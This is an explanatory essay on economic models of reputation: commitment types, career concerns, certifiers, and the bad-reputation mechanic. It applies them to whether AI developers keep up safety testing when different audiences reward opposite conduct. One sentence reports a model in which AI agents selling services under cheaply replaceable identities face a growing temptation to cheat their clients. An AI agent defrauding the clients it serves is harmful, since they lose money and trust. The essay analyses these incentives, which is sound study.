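# Reputation when audiences want opposite things: the economic models and what they predict for AI developers' safety conduct

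## What a reputation model is, and when reputation makes a firm behave

In economics, a firm's reputation is what other people believe about traits of the firm that they cannot observe directly, such as its competence or honesty. They base these beliefs on the firm's past conduct, and the beliefs affect what they will pay. Economists have built formal models of reputation since around 1980. The best-known result is that a firm that expects to be in business for a long time will often give up some profit to behave well now so that people trust it later, even if no contract or regulator forces it to. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply this result to the companies that build AI systems, and hope that fear of bad press will keep those companies careful.

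The result depends on the assumption that everybody whose opinion matters to the firm wants roughly the same thing from it. That is doubtful for an AI developer, which may answer to consumers, corporate customers, government buyers, employees and investors. Each of these is an *audience*, meaning a group whose beliefs about the firm affect what the firm earns. A developer's *safeguards* are the limits it puts on its models or their use, such as refusals, usage terms, testing or a delayed release. A usage term could please the developer's engineers but lose it a defence contract. Two audiences are *opposed* when the same conduct makes one pay more and the other pay less. The one-audience case comes first because the effect of a second audience is easiest to see as a change to it.

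### The parts of the model

Suppose a company sells an AI diagnostic assistant to hospitals and updates it every month. Before each update, the company can run a full set of safety tests or skip them to save money. Hospitals pay at the start of the month, before they can tell whether the company ran the tests.

Some companies would run the tests whatever they cost, perhaps because the founders insist on it, and others never would. A company's *type* is a lasting trait of this kind, which the company knows and the hospitals don't. Its *reputation*, λ, is the probability hospitals assign to its being the careful type. They assign probability μ = 1 − λ to its being careless.

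Hospitals revise λ as evidence comes in, and the models assume they use Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the old probability of a type by how likely that type was to produce the evidence, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall. Suppose a tested update goes a month without a serious incident 90% of the time, an untested one does so 60% of the time, and hospitals start at λ = 0.5. After a clean month, λ becomes (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6. After an incident, it becomes (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2. The incident moves λ three times as far because the careless company is four times as likely as the careful one to have an incident, while the careful company is only 1.5 times as likely to have a clean month.

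If a month's service is worth 10 to a hospital when the company has tested and nothing when it hasn't, and the company can charge the full expected value, the price is 10 times the probability the hospital assigns to the company having tested. At λ = 0.5 the price is 5. It rises to 6 after a clean month and drops to 2 after an incident.

A company deciding whether to test weighs the cost today against a better price later. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on next period's earnings relative to this period's. If δ = 0.9 and a period is a month, earning 10 next month is worth the same to the company as earning 9 now. A low δ can mean that the company is impatient, or that there is a real chance it won't exist next month.

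The last part is *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a reputation model, the audience's expectations about how each type behaves must also be correct. The price depends on what hospitals expect the company to do, and the company's conduct depends in turn on the price. An equilibrium is *pooling* if different types act alike, so that audiences learn nothing about a company's type from its conduct, and *separating* if the types act differently and their conduct reveals which type they are.

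### One audience, one lapse

In the simplest case there is no noise, so hospitals find out at the end of each month whether the company tested. They pay p = 10 as long as it has always tested, and never buy again after one lapse. Testing costs c = 4.

A company that always tests earns p − c every month, which comes to (p − c)/(1 − δ) in present value, or 6/0.1 = 60. If it skips the tests once, it keeps the whole 10 this month and gets nothing afterwards. So it behaves if (p − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ p, and this rearranges to

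c ≤ δp.

With p = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9, and a cost of 4 is well below it. At a cost of 9, the company would earn 1 a month forever, which has a present value of 10, the same amount it could get by cheating once.

The condition is crude, but it shows how much the company's conduct depends on how quickly lapses are discovered. If lapses came to light once a year instead of once a month, the relevant discount factor would be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28. The most the company would spend on tests each month would fall to 2.8, so it would now skip them.

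Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, distinguish two ways to explain why hospitals would never come back after a lapse. The first is to say that the company and its customers happen to be in an equilibrium where a lapse ends trust, and to call that "reputation". But other equilibria exist too, including one in which hospitals never trust and the company never tests. Nothing in the set-up gives hospitals any reason to expect more from a company that has tested a hundred times than from one that has just opened. The second explanation is the hidden type. If hospitals think the company might be one that always tests, a lapse proves that it isn't, and a long clean record makes it more likely that it is.

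### Where the effort comes from

Most of the theory grew out of models in which an ordinary firm imitates a *commitment type*, an imagined kind of firm that always acts the same way, whatever it would gain by changing. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used this idea to explain why a chain store might fight every small rival that enters its markets, even at a loss. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the store is a "tough" type that always fights, an ordinary store gains by fighting early on to pass for the tough type.

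Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later turned this into a general guarantee, which Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates with a small game. A firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. When the customer buys the expensive product, the firm gets 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. When the customer buys the cheap one, the firm gets 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. The customer wants the expensive product only if the firm has chosen high effort. If the game is played once, the firm chooses low effort and the customer buys the cheap product. If it is repeated forever and the firm's discount factor δ is at least 1/2, the firm's average payoff can be anywhere between 1 and 2.

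Now suppose customers believe that the firm might be a committed type, one that always works hard. An ordinary firm can copy that type. In the simplest equilibria, those without randomising, customers expect a firm that does this to slack in at most one period, and once they see it work hard in that period, they believe from then on that it is the committed type. The firm therefore loses at most one period's income by copying, so its average payoff can't fall below 2δ, or 1.8 at δ = 0.9, which rules out the dismal equilibrium. The prior probability that customers give to the committed type can be tiny as long as it isn't zero, though in general a smaller probability requires a more patient firm.

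Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of *career concerns* needs no commitment type. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), give the standard version. A worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Neither the worker nor employers know the worker's ability, and each period employers pay what they expect the output to be. Extra effort raises output, which employers partly attribute to ability, so it raises every later wage. But employers know how much effort a worker in that position will put in, and subtract it when they judge ability. The worker still has to supply that effort, because anyone who held back would look less able than they are.

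In Mailath and Samuelson's *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be* (1998), a firm is either competent or inept, and inept firms always give low effort. A competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept. Unlike in the imitation story, there is no type that always behaves well for it to copy. In the hospital example, this would be a company that can test and does so because hospitals worry about companies that can't. Wolitzky points out that the distinction between copying good types and separating from bad ones no longer holds once there are more than two types. Holmström's worker, for example, does both.

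The difference still matters when applying the models, because the two explanations depend on different facts. Imitation requires an audience that thinks a truly committed firm might exist. For separation, the audience must fear incompetence, and incompetent firms must be unable to fake good conduct easily.

### Why the incentive fades

All of these incentives depend on customers being unsure about the company. In the example where hospitals see only incidents, suppose λ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A clean month then moves λ to 0.993 and an incident moves it to 0.961, so the gap in next month's price between a clean month and a bad one shrinks from 4 to about 0.32. Testing raises the chance of a clean month by 0.3, so after discounting at δ = 0.9, the amount it earns the company through next month's price falls from about 1.08 to about 0.09. Tests that cost 1 would therefore pay for themselves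 through next month's price alone when hospitals are unsure, but not when they are nearly certain. Once they are nearly certain, their belief will also stay high for a good while whatever the company does.

In Holmström's model, effort falls towards zero as each new year's output counts for less in employers' estimate of a worker's ability. Suppose employers learn as much from one year's output as they knew at the start. The first year's output then makes up half of their next estimate, and the ninth year's makes up a tenth.

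Mailath and Samuelson reach a more pessimistic result. When firms never change type, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, with conduct depending only on reputation, in which the competent firm works at all. A firm with a high enough reputation would stop working. Customers would foresee that, so a high reputation would be worth nothing and no firm would work to get one. The same reasoning then applies to each lower level of reputation, back to the firm's starting point. This doesn't happen in Holmström's model because an able worker produces more even when idle, so employers will pay for ability itself.

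The remedy is a little perverse. If customers think that a good firm may at any time be replaced by an inept one, through a sale or a change of management say, their belief can never get close to certainty, and if effort is cheap enough an equilibrium exists in which the competent firm always works. It helps the firm that its customers never quite stop worrying. (The bad equilibrium doesn't go away. If nobody expects effort, nobody pays for it.)

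Commitment types don't solve the problem permanently either, at least when customers see conduct only through noisy results. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a firm can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest if customers knew its type. The firm always ends up cheating a little, because a bad result might be bad luck, but over time the small cheats form a statistical pattern that customers can detect. This can take very long if the firm is patient, and Mailath presents the theorem as a result about the long run. If customers see every act perfectly, an ordinary firm can copy the committed type indefinitely.

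The kind of news that reaches the audience also affects how fast the incentive fades, and for which firms. Wolitzky's notes cover a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which quality itself changes with past investment. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove quality is high, firms invest when their reputations are poor and stop when their reputations are good. If customers learn only from breakdowns that prove quality is low, well-regarded firms invest because they have the most to lose, while a firm that has already had a breakdown stops investing. News about AI safety looks more like the breakdown case, though that is an inference and not part of the model. If it is right, reputation would give the least incentive to invest in safety to the developers that most need one.

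### Models of AI safety with a single audience

Two models from 2025 apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers, and both include only one paying audience. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues asked whether press coverage could make developers careful without government help. Their model pairs developers ("creators") from one population with users from another. A creator makes either an unsafe product or, at extra cost, a safe one. In the main runs, the creator earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts the product, safe or not. The user loses more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one.

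Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow the media. They pay a small fee for good media, which identify a creator correctly with probability 0.9 in the baseline. Bad media are free and no more accurate than a coin toss. The media's verdict serves as the creator's reputation, and no player applies Bayes' rule. Strategies spread because players copy others who have earned more.

Safety brings a creator extra income only from users who read good media. A safe creator sells to such a user nine times in ten and an unsafe creator one time in ten, so at 0.4 per sale, safety brings in an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 per such user. If safety costs 0.1, it pays only while more than about 31% of users read good media. This condition has the same form as c ≤ δp, with the share of informed customers in place of patience.

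It also accounts for the cycles that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found. When most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe creators then spread by exploiting these users, which makes good media worth paying for again. Cooperation broke down altogether when reports were too unreliable, when safety cost more than about 0.25, or when the reader's fee exceeded about 0.35. The outcome also depended on the starting point. Of about 1.17 million initial mixes of strategies, 38.6% ended with every creator unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. Simulated small populations did escape that state when players occasionally tried a strategy at random. All of these figures depend on payoffs that the researchers assumed, so they show what press coverage could do under those conditions, not how strongly it affects any actual developer.

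The earlier *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models more types of actor, including regulators who may punish unsafe developers and commentators who decide whether to investigate. In that model too, an unsafe product is never worth more to a user than a safe one.

So neither model includes a customer who would pay extra for fewer safeguards. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also limit safety to harms that fall on the immediate user, and say that wider social harms would need a substantially different model. Refusing to help a user attack someone else protects a person who isn't a customer, so in a model of this kind it would earn the developer nothing.

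Even with a single audience, a better reputation need not mean better conduct. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets where AI agents sell services under identities they can cheaply replace. It shows that a larger reputation raises both the future income an agent would lose by cheating and the amount of clients' money it could take. The temptation to cheat can therefore grow with the reputation, although this does not by itself make cheating the better choice.

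### The questions to ask of a given firm

The one-audience models assume answers to five questions that have to be investigated for a real firm. The first is what each audience rewards, and whether a better reputation still benefits the firm once all the rewards and penalties are added up. The second is what an act reveals about the firm's type. The models above assume that doing the right thing makes a firm look good, but it sometimes makes an honest firm look bad. The third is what a statement reveals, given that listeners may wonder why the firm chose to make it. The fourth is whether every audience observes every act or only the acts aimed at it. The fifth is what the firm can say to all its audiences at once. The question about rewards comes first because there is little point in asking what a firm can credibly signal before knowing whether any audience would reward it.

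## First step: list the audiences and add up what a reputation earns from them

Suppose the company that sells the diagnostic assistant finds a second group of customers. Some telehealth start-ups want each update on the day it is ready, and they see a company that runs the full tests as slow. They will pay q a month to a company that has shown it skips the tests, and nothing to a company that runs them. All customers get the same version of the product, so the company can't run the tests for the hospitals and skip them for the start-ups.

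A company that always tests still earns (p − c)/(1 − δ) in present value. If it skips the tests, it keeps the hospitals' p this month and loses them for good, but from next month it collects q from the start-ups. That is worth p + δq/(1 − δ). Testing pays if

(p − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ p + δq/(1 − δ),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

c ≤ δ(p − q).

With p = 10, c = 4 and δ = 0.9, the condition fails once q exceeds about 5.6. A more patient company would still test at slightly higher values of q. At q = 5.8, for example, a δ of 0.96 is enough. At q = 6 patience stops helping, because a company earns 6 a month whether it tests or is known for skipping tests. When q ≥ p, the company won't pay anything for testing, however patient it is. With a single audience, a patient enough company would pay any cost below p.

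If q is larger than p, the company wants the hospitals to distrust it. At q = 12, it would keep skipping the tests even if running them cut its costs by as much as 1.8 a month.

### Adding up payments, not heads

Real audiences rarely pay all or nothing. The start-ups might buy a tested product at a lower price, and some hospitals might keep buying after a lapse. Each audience's contribution to the value of a reputation for care is what it pays a firm it believes to be careful minus what it pays a firm it believes to be careless. The most a company will spend on tests each month is δ times the sum of these contributions. In the example, the hospitals contribute +10 and the start-ups −q.

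The sum depends on how much more each audience would pay, and counting audiences instead is a common mistake. Suppose four groups of customers would each pay 1 more for untested updates, and one hospital network would pay 10 more for tested ones. The differences add up to 6 in favor of testing, so at δ = 0.9 the company will spend up to 5.4 a month on tests. A large contract with a customer who prefers untested updates can likewise outweigh a great many consumers who would each pay a little more for safety. The amounts to compare are profits, not revenues, and they needn't come from purchases. Employees who like a company's reputation contribute by staying, or by accepting lower wages than they could get elsewhere, and investors contribute by supplying capital more cheaply. An audience that complains but doesn't affect profits adds nothing to the sum.

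Another mistake is to treat a disagreement about emphasis as full opposition. Suppose the start-ups complain about the delay but would pay 6 for a tested update and 5 for an untested one. Their difference is +1, so they aren't opposed to the hospitals, and the company will spend at most 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 a month on tests. Someone who heard the complaints might count the start-ups as an opposed audience with q = 5 and wrongly conclude that the limit is 4.5.

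### When payments vary with reputation

So far the audiences have been certain about the company, both before and after a lapse. Usually they are uncertain, and what they pay depends on the company's reputation, λ. The company's total earnings from all audiences, as a function of λ, are its *return to reputation*. For now, we assume the company has the same reputation with both audiences.

The table shows four possible returns, with amounts invented for illustration. In each case the hospitals pay most when λ = 1 and the start-ups pay most when λ = 0.

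| λ | Linear: 60λ + 40(1 − λ) | Equal weights: 50λ + 50(1 − λ) | Concave: 60√λ + 40√(1 − λ) | Convex: 60λ² + 40(1 − λ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 50 | 62.6 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 50 | 68.9 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 50 | 71.8 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 54 | 50 | 72.1 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 50 | 71.6 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 50 | 69.6 | 49 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

In the linear case, a firm that served only the hospitals would gain 60 if its reputation went from certainly careless to certainly careful. A firm that also serves the start-ups gains 20, so it still has an incentive to be safe, but one that is two-thirds smaller.

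With equal weights, the firm earns 50 whatever its reputation. In this case, called *collapse*, a better reputation brings no net gain and so gives the firm no reason to behave well. The firm may still care about safety for other reasons, such as its founders' convictions or the threat of lawsuits.

In the concave case, earnings peak at λ = 9/13, or about 0.69. A firm above that point gains by looking less safe than people think it is. This is *reversal*, the case in which a firm gains by looking less like the type that a given audience trusts. With the incident rates from the earlier hospital example, a clean month raises a λ of 0.9 to about 0.93, and an incident lowers it to 0.69, the peak. The firm earns 68.4 after the clean month and 72.1 after the incident. Testing makes a clean month 30 percentage points more likely, so it costs the firm about 1 in next month's discounted earnings,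 in addition to the price of the tests.

In the convex case, the firm earns the least, 24, at λ = 0.4. It would earn more with a strong reputation for either kind of conduct, and two similar firms can end up on opposite sides of this low point. In the same one-month-ahead calculation, a firm at λ = 0.7 earns about 38 after a clean month and 24 after an incident, so it has a reason to test. A firm at λ = 0.3 earns 24 after a clean month and 33 after an incident, so it has a reason not to test.

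Whether the firm gains from looking safer depends on the size of the jumps in its reputation as well as the slope of earnings at its current reputation. At λ = 0.5, earnings are rising in λ, but the firm earns 28 both after a clean month, which takes λ to 0.6, and after an incident, which takes it to 0.2.

The curvature also determines whether the firm wants people to learn if it is careful. Suppose λ is 0.4 and everybody is about to learn the truth. There is a 40% chance that the firm turns out careful and earns 60, and a 60% chance that it turns out careless and earns 40, so it will earn 48 on average. While people are unsure, it earns 24 in the convex case and 68.9 in the concave case, so it wants them to learn the truth only in the convex case.

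### What bends the curve

The exact curve for any real firm is hard to know, but some facts about how audiences buy give a good idea of its shape.

Many buyers have a threshold. Bond markets have a well-documented one, though it concerns the reputation of borrowers, not of the agencies that rate them. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit rating industry*, a survey of the economics of rating agencies, describe a "cliff effect" in which a downgrade below investment grade can set off massive sales, because regulations restrict many institutional investors to bonds rated investment grade. With two audiences, the relationship between reputation and earnings depends on how high the thresholds are. Suppose each audience pays 50 if it gives the firm at least a 0.7 chance of being the type it likes, and nothing otherwise. A firm with λ between 0.3 and 0.7 then sells to nobody, while a firm outside that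 range earns 50. If both thresholds are 0.3 instead, a firm in the same range sells to both audiences and earns 100, while a firm outside it still earns 50.

Exclusion from a contract produces a more abrupt reversal. Let the hospitals pay 60λ, and let a second buyer pay 40 unless λ rises above 0.9, at which point it bars the firm. Each improvement in reputation is worth having up to 0.9, where the firm earns 94. One step further and it earns about 55, and even a perfect reputation brings in only 60. A government buyer that barred an AI developer for being too attached to its usage terms would create a drop of this kind. (That application is an inference from the arithmetic; the models described below deal with rating agencies and ordinary sellers.)

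Other buyers keep buying but at a lower price. If the price falls slightly at the first doubt and more steeply as doubt grows, the curve is concave. In the table's concave case, start-ups that see a 50% chance that the firm is careful still pay 28 of their 40. In the convex case they pay 10, because even a little doubt deters them.

Finally, the audiences may affect each other. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2012), in *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, give the example of a manager seeking a promotion that either of two directors can veto. The manager needs some support from both, so strong support from only one isn't worth much. In a two-period version of their model, the directors' final payments are 2λ and 2(1 − λ), which always add up to 2, an exact case of collapse. To represent the veto, they add γ times the square root of the product of the two payments, a term that is large only if both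 payments are reasonably large. With γ = 1, the manager's total is 2 at either extreme and peaks at 3 when λ = 0.5, even though each director's payment is linear in λ.

### Certifiers who can look too accurate

Economists have worked out the interior peak most fully for certifiers, usually using credit-rating agencies as their example. Investors paid for ratings by subscription until the early 1970s. According to Jeon and Lovo, the agencies then began to charge bond issuers, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to read rating books without paying. An agency's income now comes from the firms it rates, but a rating is worth buying only if investors believe it. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) describes the resulting incentive to seem tough to investors and lenient to issuers.

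*Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier with two groups of clients, good sellers and bad sellers, who want opposite things from it. A good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing, but only the seller knows which it is. Bad products are so common that nobody will buy without a certificate. The certifier charges every applicant the same fee in advance. It always passes good products and catches bad ones with a probability that depends on its methods and effort. Good sellers also place some value on their own products, so they can keep them if they find the price too low.

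Good sellers want the certifier to be as accurate as possible, since greater accuracy raises the price of a certified product. Bad sellers also want the certificate to be worth something, but they need a fair chance of getting one. The table shows the results of Bouvard and Levy's formulas for an illustrative market with 100 sellers (40 with good products), a fee of 0.2, and good sellers' own valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1.

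| Share of bad products caught | Good sellers applying | Bad sellers applying | Total applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 67% | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 71% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 75% | 24 | 24 | 48 |

At first, better detection brings in more sellers of both kinds. Between detection rates of 67% and 71%, bad sellers begin to leave, but more good sellers join, so the total still rises. Above 71%, the certifier loses more bad sellers than it gains good ones. Because the fee is fixed, its profit is proportional to the number of applicants, so a reputation for catching 75% earns it less than a reputation for catching 71%.

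Bouvard and Levy then add an earlier period in which the certifier can build a reputation. Nobody, including the certifier, knows for sure how good its methods are, and everybody later learns whether a bad product slipped through. A certifier with a poor reputation puts in extra effort to catch bad products. Above a certain level of reputation, the certifier instead spends resources on making its checks worse. It does this only to attract more bad sellers next time. Nobody bribes it, and it gets its fee whether or not the product passes. In the one-audience models, by contrast, a well-regarded firm at worst stops trying. Making the checks worse also hurts the market as a whole, because only good products create gains from trade and more accuracy always brings more of them to market.

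Competition between certifiers can strengthen or weaken their incentive to be accurate, depending on whether sellers can use more than one. If each seller may use only one, good sellers go to the certifier with the better reputation, and bad sellers have to follow because a certificate that no good seller holds is worthless. Each certifier is then less inclined to degrade its checks, because it could lose the whole market. If sellers can collect certificates from both, and a second one is cheap enough, every applicant gets both. Bad sellers then care about their chance of passing both sets of checks, so each certifier wants to look less accurate than it would if it were alone.

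This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the fee can't change with the certifier's reputation, so a more trusted certifier can't make up for lost applicants by charging more. The second is that good sellers' valuations are distributed in a suitable way. Without that, profit may rise with accuracy and never peak. The published version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2018), therefore claims only that profit *can* be hump-shaped.

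The certifier in this model has one reputation, which all audiences share. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, gives the rating agency two: a public one among investors for being credible, and a private one among issuers for being lenient. In markets with few issuers, the agency may inflate ratings to build both, because an issuer that comes back repeatedly can learn things about the agency that investors don't know. Frenkel uses this to explain why inflation before the 2008 financial crisis occurred specifically in ratings of mortgage-backed securities and similar structured products, which came from a small number of issuers. For other firms, the lesson is to look at how concentrated an audience is as well as how much it pays, because a few large repeat customers can notice favours more easily than thousands of small ones.

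### Career concerns with a divided audience

The certification result might look like a peculiarity of certificates. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *What is a good reputation?*, show that it isn't. They use standard examples from industrial economics and a two-period career-concerns model to argue that, when audiences want different things, it is not obvious what a "good" reputation even is. Their 2012 draft works out a model of this kind, starting from Holmström's worker, whose pay rises in a straight line with estimated ability. Bar-Isaac and Deb replace the straight line with any return to reputation, R, and find that the worker chooses effort so that

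marginal cost of effort = (1/(h + 1)) × (average slope of R around the present reputation).

Here h measures how sure the audience already was, compared with how much it learns from one more result. The average is over the reputations the worker might end up with by luck. If R is a straight line, the slope is the same everywhere and effort doesn't depend on reputation. If R is concave, effort falls as reputation improves, and if R is convex, it rises. Where R slopes downwards, the worker puts effort into looking like the opposite type.

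One of their examples is a monopolist selling to two consumers with opposite tastes, whose ideal products are at positions 1 and −1. Each consumer's valuation falls with the square of the distance from their ideal. Suppose there is no uncertainty, each consumer would pay 3 for an ideal product, and both face the same price. A product at the midpoint is worth 2 to each of them, so the monopolist earns 4. A product at either consumer's ideal earns 3 from that consumer and nothing from the other. Earnings are lowest, at roughly 2.5, about 0.32 to either side of the midpoint. A monopolist known for a position of 0.2 would therefore like to move towards the middle, while one at 0.5 would like to move outwards. If the consumers would pay only 1.5 for an ideal product, the midpoint earns 1 and each extreme earns 1.5, so the best reputation is at one side. Whether compromise earns more depends on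 how much the audiences want the product compared with how much they mind a poor fit.

In the other example, the audiences aren't opposed, because all customers prefer higher quality, though some would pay more for it than others. A firm of uncertain quality competes with a rival whose quality is known to be 1. If the firm's expected quality is also 1, the two products are interchangeable, competition drives prices down and the firm earns nothing. At an expected quality of 1.5 it earns 2/9, and at 0.5 it earns 1/18, from customers who want something cheaper. So a firm slightly below its rival gains by looking worse. A reversal in a firm's conduct therefore doesn't by itself prove that it has opposed audiences, since the firm may only be trying to differentiate itself from a competitor.

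A firm that wants a reputation in the middle may also overshoot. In *Horizontal reputation* (Bouvard and Levy, 2015), a firm earns most when people place it at some ideal point, for instance because that point balances the wishes of different clienteles. The two-period model has one equilibrium, in which the firm moves towards the ideal in proportion to its distance from it. At δ = 0.9, if one new observation tells people as much as they already knew and the cost of moving the product by a is a²/2, the firm covers 45% of the gap. Bouvard and Levy give the example of a newspaper that investigates harder if readers suspect it of protecting its advertisers and less if it seems too impartial.

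When the game goes on forever, there are two equilibria of this proportional kind. In one, the firm moves part of the way to the ideal, which leaves it and its customers better off in total than if it had ignored its reputation. In the other, the firm overshoots the ideal on average. It reacts this strongly because it expects to overreact in future too, which makes any remaining gap more damaging. The overshooting can leave the firm and its customers worse off in total than if it had ignored its reputation.

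## Second step: check whether the right act makes an honest firm look bad

So far, running the safety tests has always made a company look more careful. In some trades, though, the right act is also the one a bad firm would choose, so an honest firm loses trust by doing it. A surgeon who recommends an operation may be right about the patient and still look like someone who operates on everybody. Even when customers want only honest work and the firm wants only to provide it, concern for its reputation can push the firm into doing the wrong thing. Customers who foresee this stay away, a result economists call *bad reputation*.

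### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives the standard example, which is about a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. A motorist who doesn't hire the mechanic gets zero. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist comes only once, and can see which repairs the mechanic has done before but not what those cars needed.

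Let u = 1 and w = 2, and let motorists start with a probability μ = 0.1 that the mechanic is bad. If an honest mechanic always does the right repair, a motorist expects to gain

(1 − μ) × 1 + μ × (½ × 1 − ½ × 2) = 1 − 1.5μ,

so motorists hire as long as μ is at most 2/3. A bad mechanic replaces every engine and an honest one replaces half of them, so by Bayes' rule each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A single tune-up brings μ down to zero, because a bad mechanic never does one.

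| Engines replaced in a row | Odds of "bad" | Chance of "bad" | Next motorist's expected gain from an honest repair policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% | −0.17 |

The fifth engine ends the mechanic's business for good. Nobody comes after that, so there are no new repairs that could change anyone's mind.

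Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and the fifth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 today and nothing afterwards. A needless tune-up loses the mechanic 2 today but proves that the mechanic is honest. If every later motorist then hires, the mechanic earns 1 on each future visit, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. The tune-up is therefore the better choice if −2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 3/4. At δ = 0.9, the tune-up is worth 7 and the right repair is worth 1. If the right repair earns u and the wrong one loses w, the cutoff is (u + w)/(2u + w).

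The fifth motorist can also work out that, whatever the car needs, an honest mechanic will now do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine. Either way the repair is right half the time, so the motorist expects to lose 0.5 and stays away at any value of μ.

But if nobody hires after four engines, the fourth engine ends the business. A mechanic with three on record therefore makes the same choice one visit earlier, and the fourth motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier visit, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic. If motorists couldn't see any of the mechanic's past repairs, every one of them would hire and expect to gain 0.85.

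An honest mechanic could not avoid this problem by doing the needless tune-up only sometimes. At μ = 0.1, a motorist will hire only if an honest mechanic replaces a failing engine at least 37% of the time. Each replacement still at least doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because honest mechanics replace no more than half of all engines. Wolitzky uses this to prove the result by contradiction, starting from the highest μ at which anyone would hire. Just below that limit, one more replacement would push μ over it, so a patient honest mechanic would strictly prefer the tune-up. No motorist would then hire him, which contradicts the assumption that some would.

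### Two versions of the theorem

The argument assumed that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Under that assumption, the theorem is that if δ is above (u + w)/(2u + w) and μ starts above zero, motorists never hire the mechanic in any equilibrium. This remains true if the bad mechanic profits from each engine he replaces and can choose when to replace one.

Without the assumption, motorists may sometimes hire. For example, the first motorist might hire and get an honest repair, after which nobody ever comes again because all later motorists expect a tune-up whatever their car needs. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody tests that expectation. The mechanic has no future business to protect, so has no reason to do the wrong repair. But the mechanic's average payoff per period is only 1 − δ, or 0.1 at δ = 0.9 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99. In general, the honest mechanic's average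 payoff goes to zero as δ approaches 1, even in the best equilibrium. This theorem is about very patient mechanics and doesn't give a cutoff above which hiring stops.

In both versions, the result holds however small the initial suspicion is. If motorists start with a one-in-a-million chance that the mechanic is bad, it takes 21 engine replacements in a row to drive them away, and the argument still works backward from the twenty-first replacement to the first visit. An honest mechanic has about one chance in two million of starting out with 21 cars that all need new engines. The collapse therefore depends on what everyone expects to happen in a situation that almost never arises, and on everyone trusting everyone else to have reasoned that far, which is a lot to expect of motorists. A mechanic who is one engine replacement away from ruin needs much less reasoning to see why a needless tune-up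 would help him. So the prediction that firms misbehave when they are close to losing their customers is more reliable than the prediction that the whole market disappears.

### When reputation is bad

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified which features of the example matter. The customers must be short-lived, so that each cares only about the current visit and none will hire the firm at a loss to learn about it. They must also be free to stop hiring the firm, because once they do, they no longer see its conduct and it can't regain their trust. If the law required every motorist to use the mechanic, an honest mechanic would do at most one needless tune-up and then always repair cars properly.

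Every policy that would persuade customers to come must also carry some risk of making the firm look bad, as honest repair does whenever a car needs an engine. And there must be another policy that lowers that risk but that customers don't want. Always doing a tune-up is such a policy when the two faults are equally common. If 80% of cars needed only a tune-up, a mechanic who always did one would be worth an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to each motorist. Motorists confident enough that the mechanic was honest would then hire even if they expected an occasional tune-up on a car that needed an engine, and the market would survive.

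Finally, losing customers must be the worst thing that can happen to the firm. Ely and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. Customers can leave in two ways, one that doesn't affect the firm's payoff and one that lowers it by 2. The act that would restore the firm's reputation sometimes makes customers leave in the more harmful way, so the firm does better by behaving well and accepting the risk of a bad sign.

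Ely and colleagues show that customers cannot avoid the problem by checking results if the evidence is even slightly unreliable. In their version, later motorists see whether each car runs after the repair, and the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong. If motorists could instead see exactly what each car had needed, a necessary engine replacement would not affect the mechanic's reputation, since honest and bad mechanics would both have made it.

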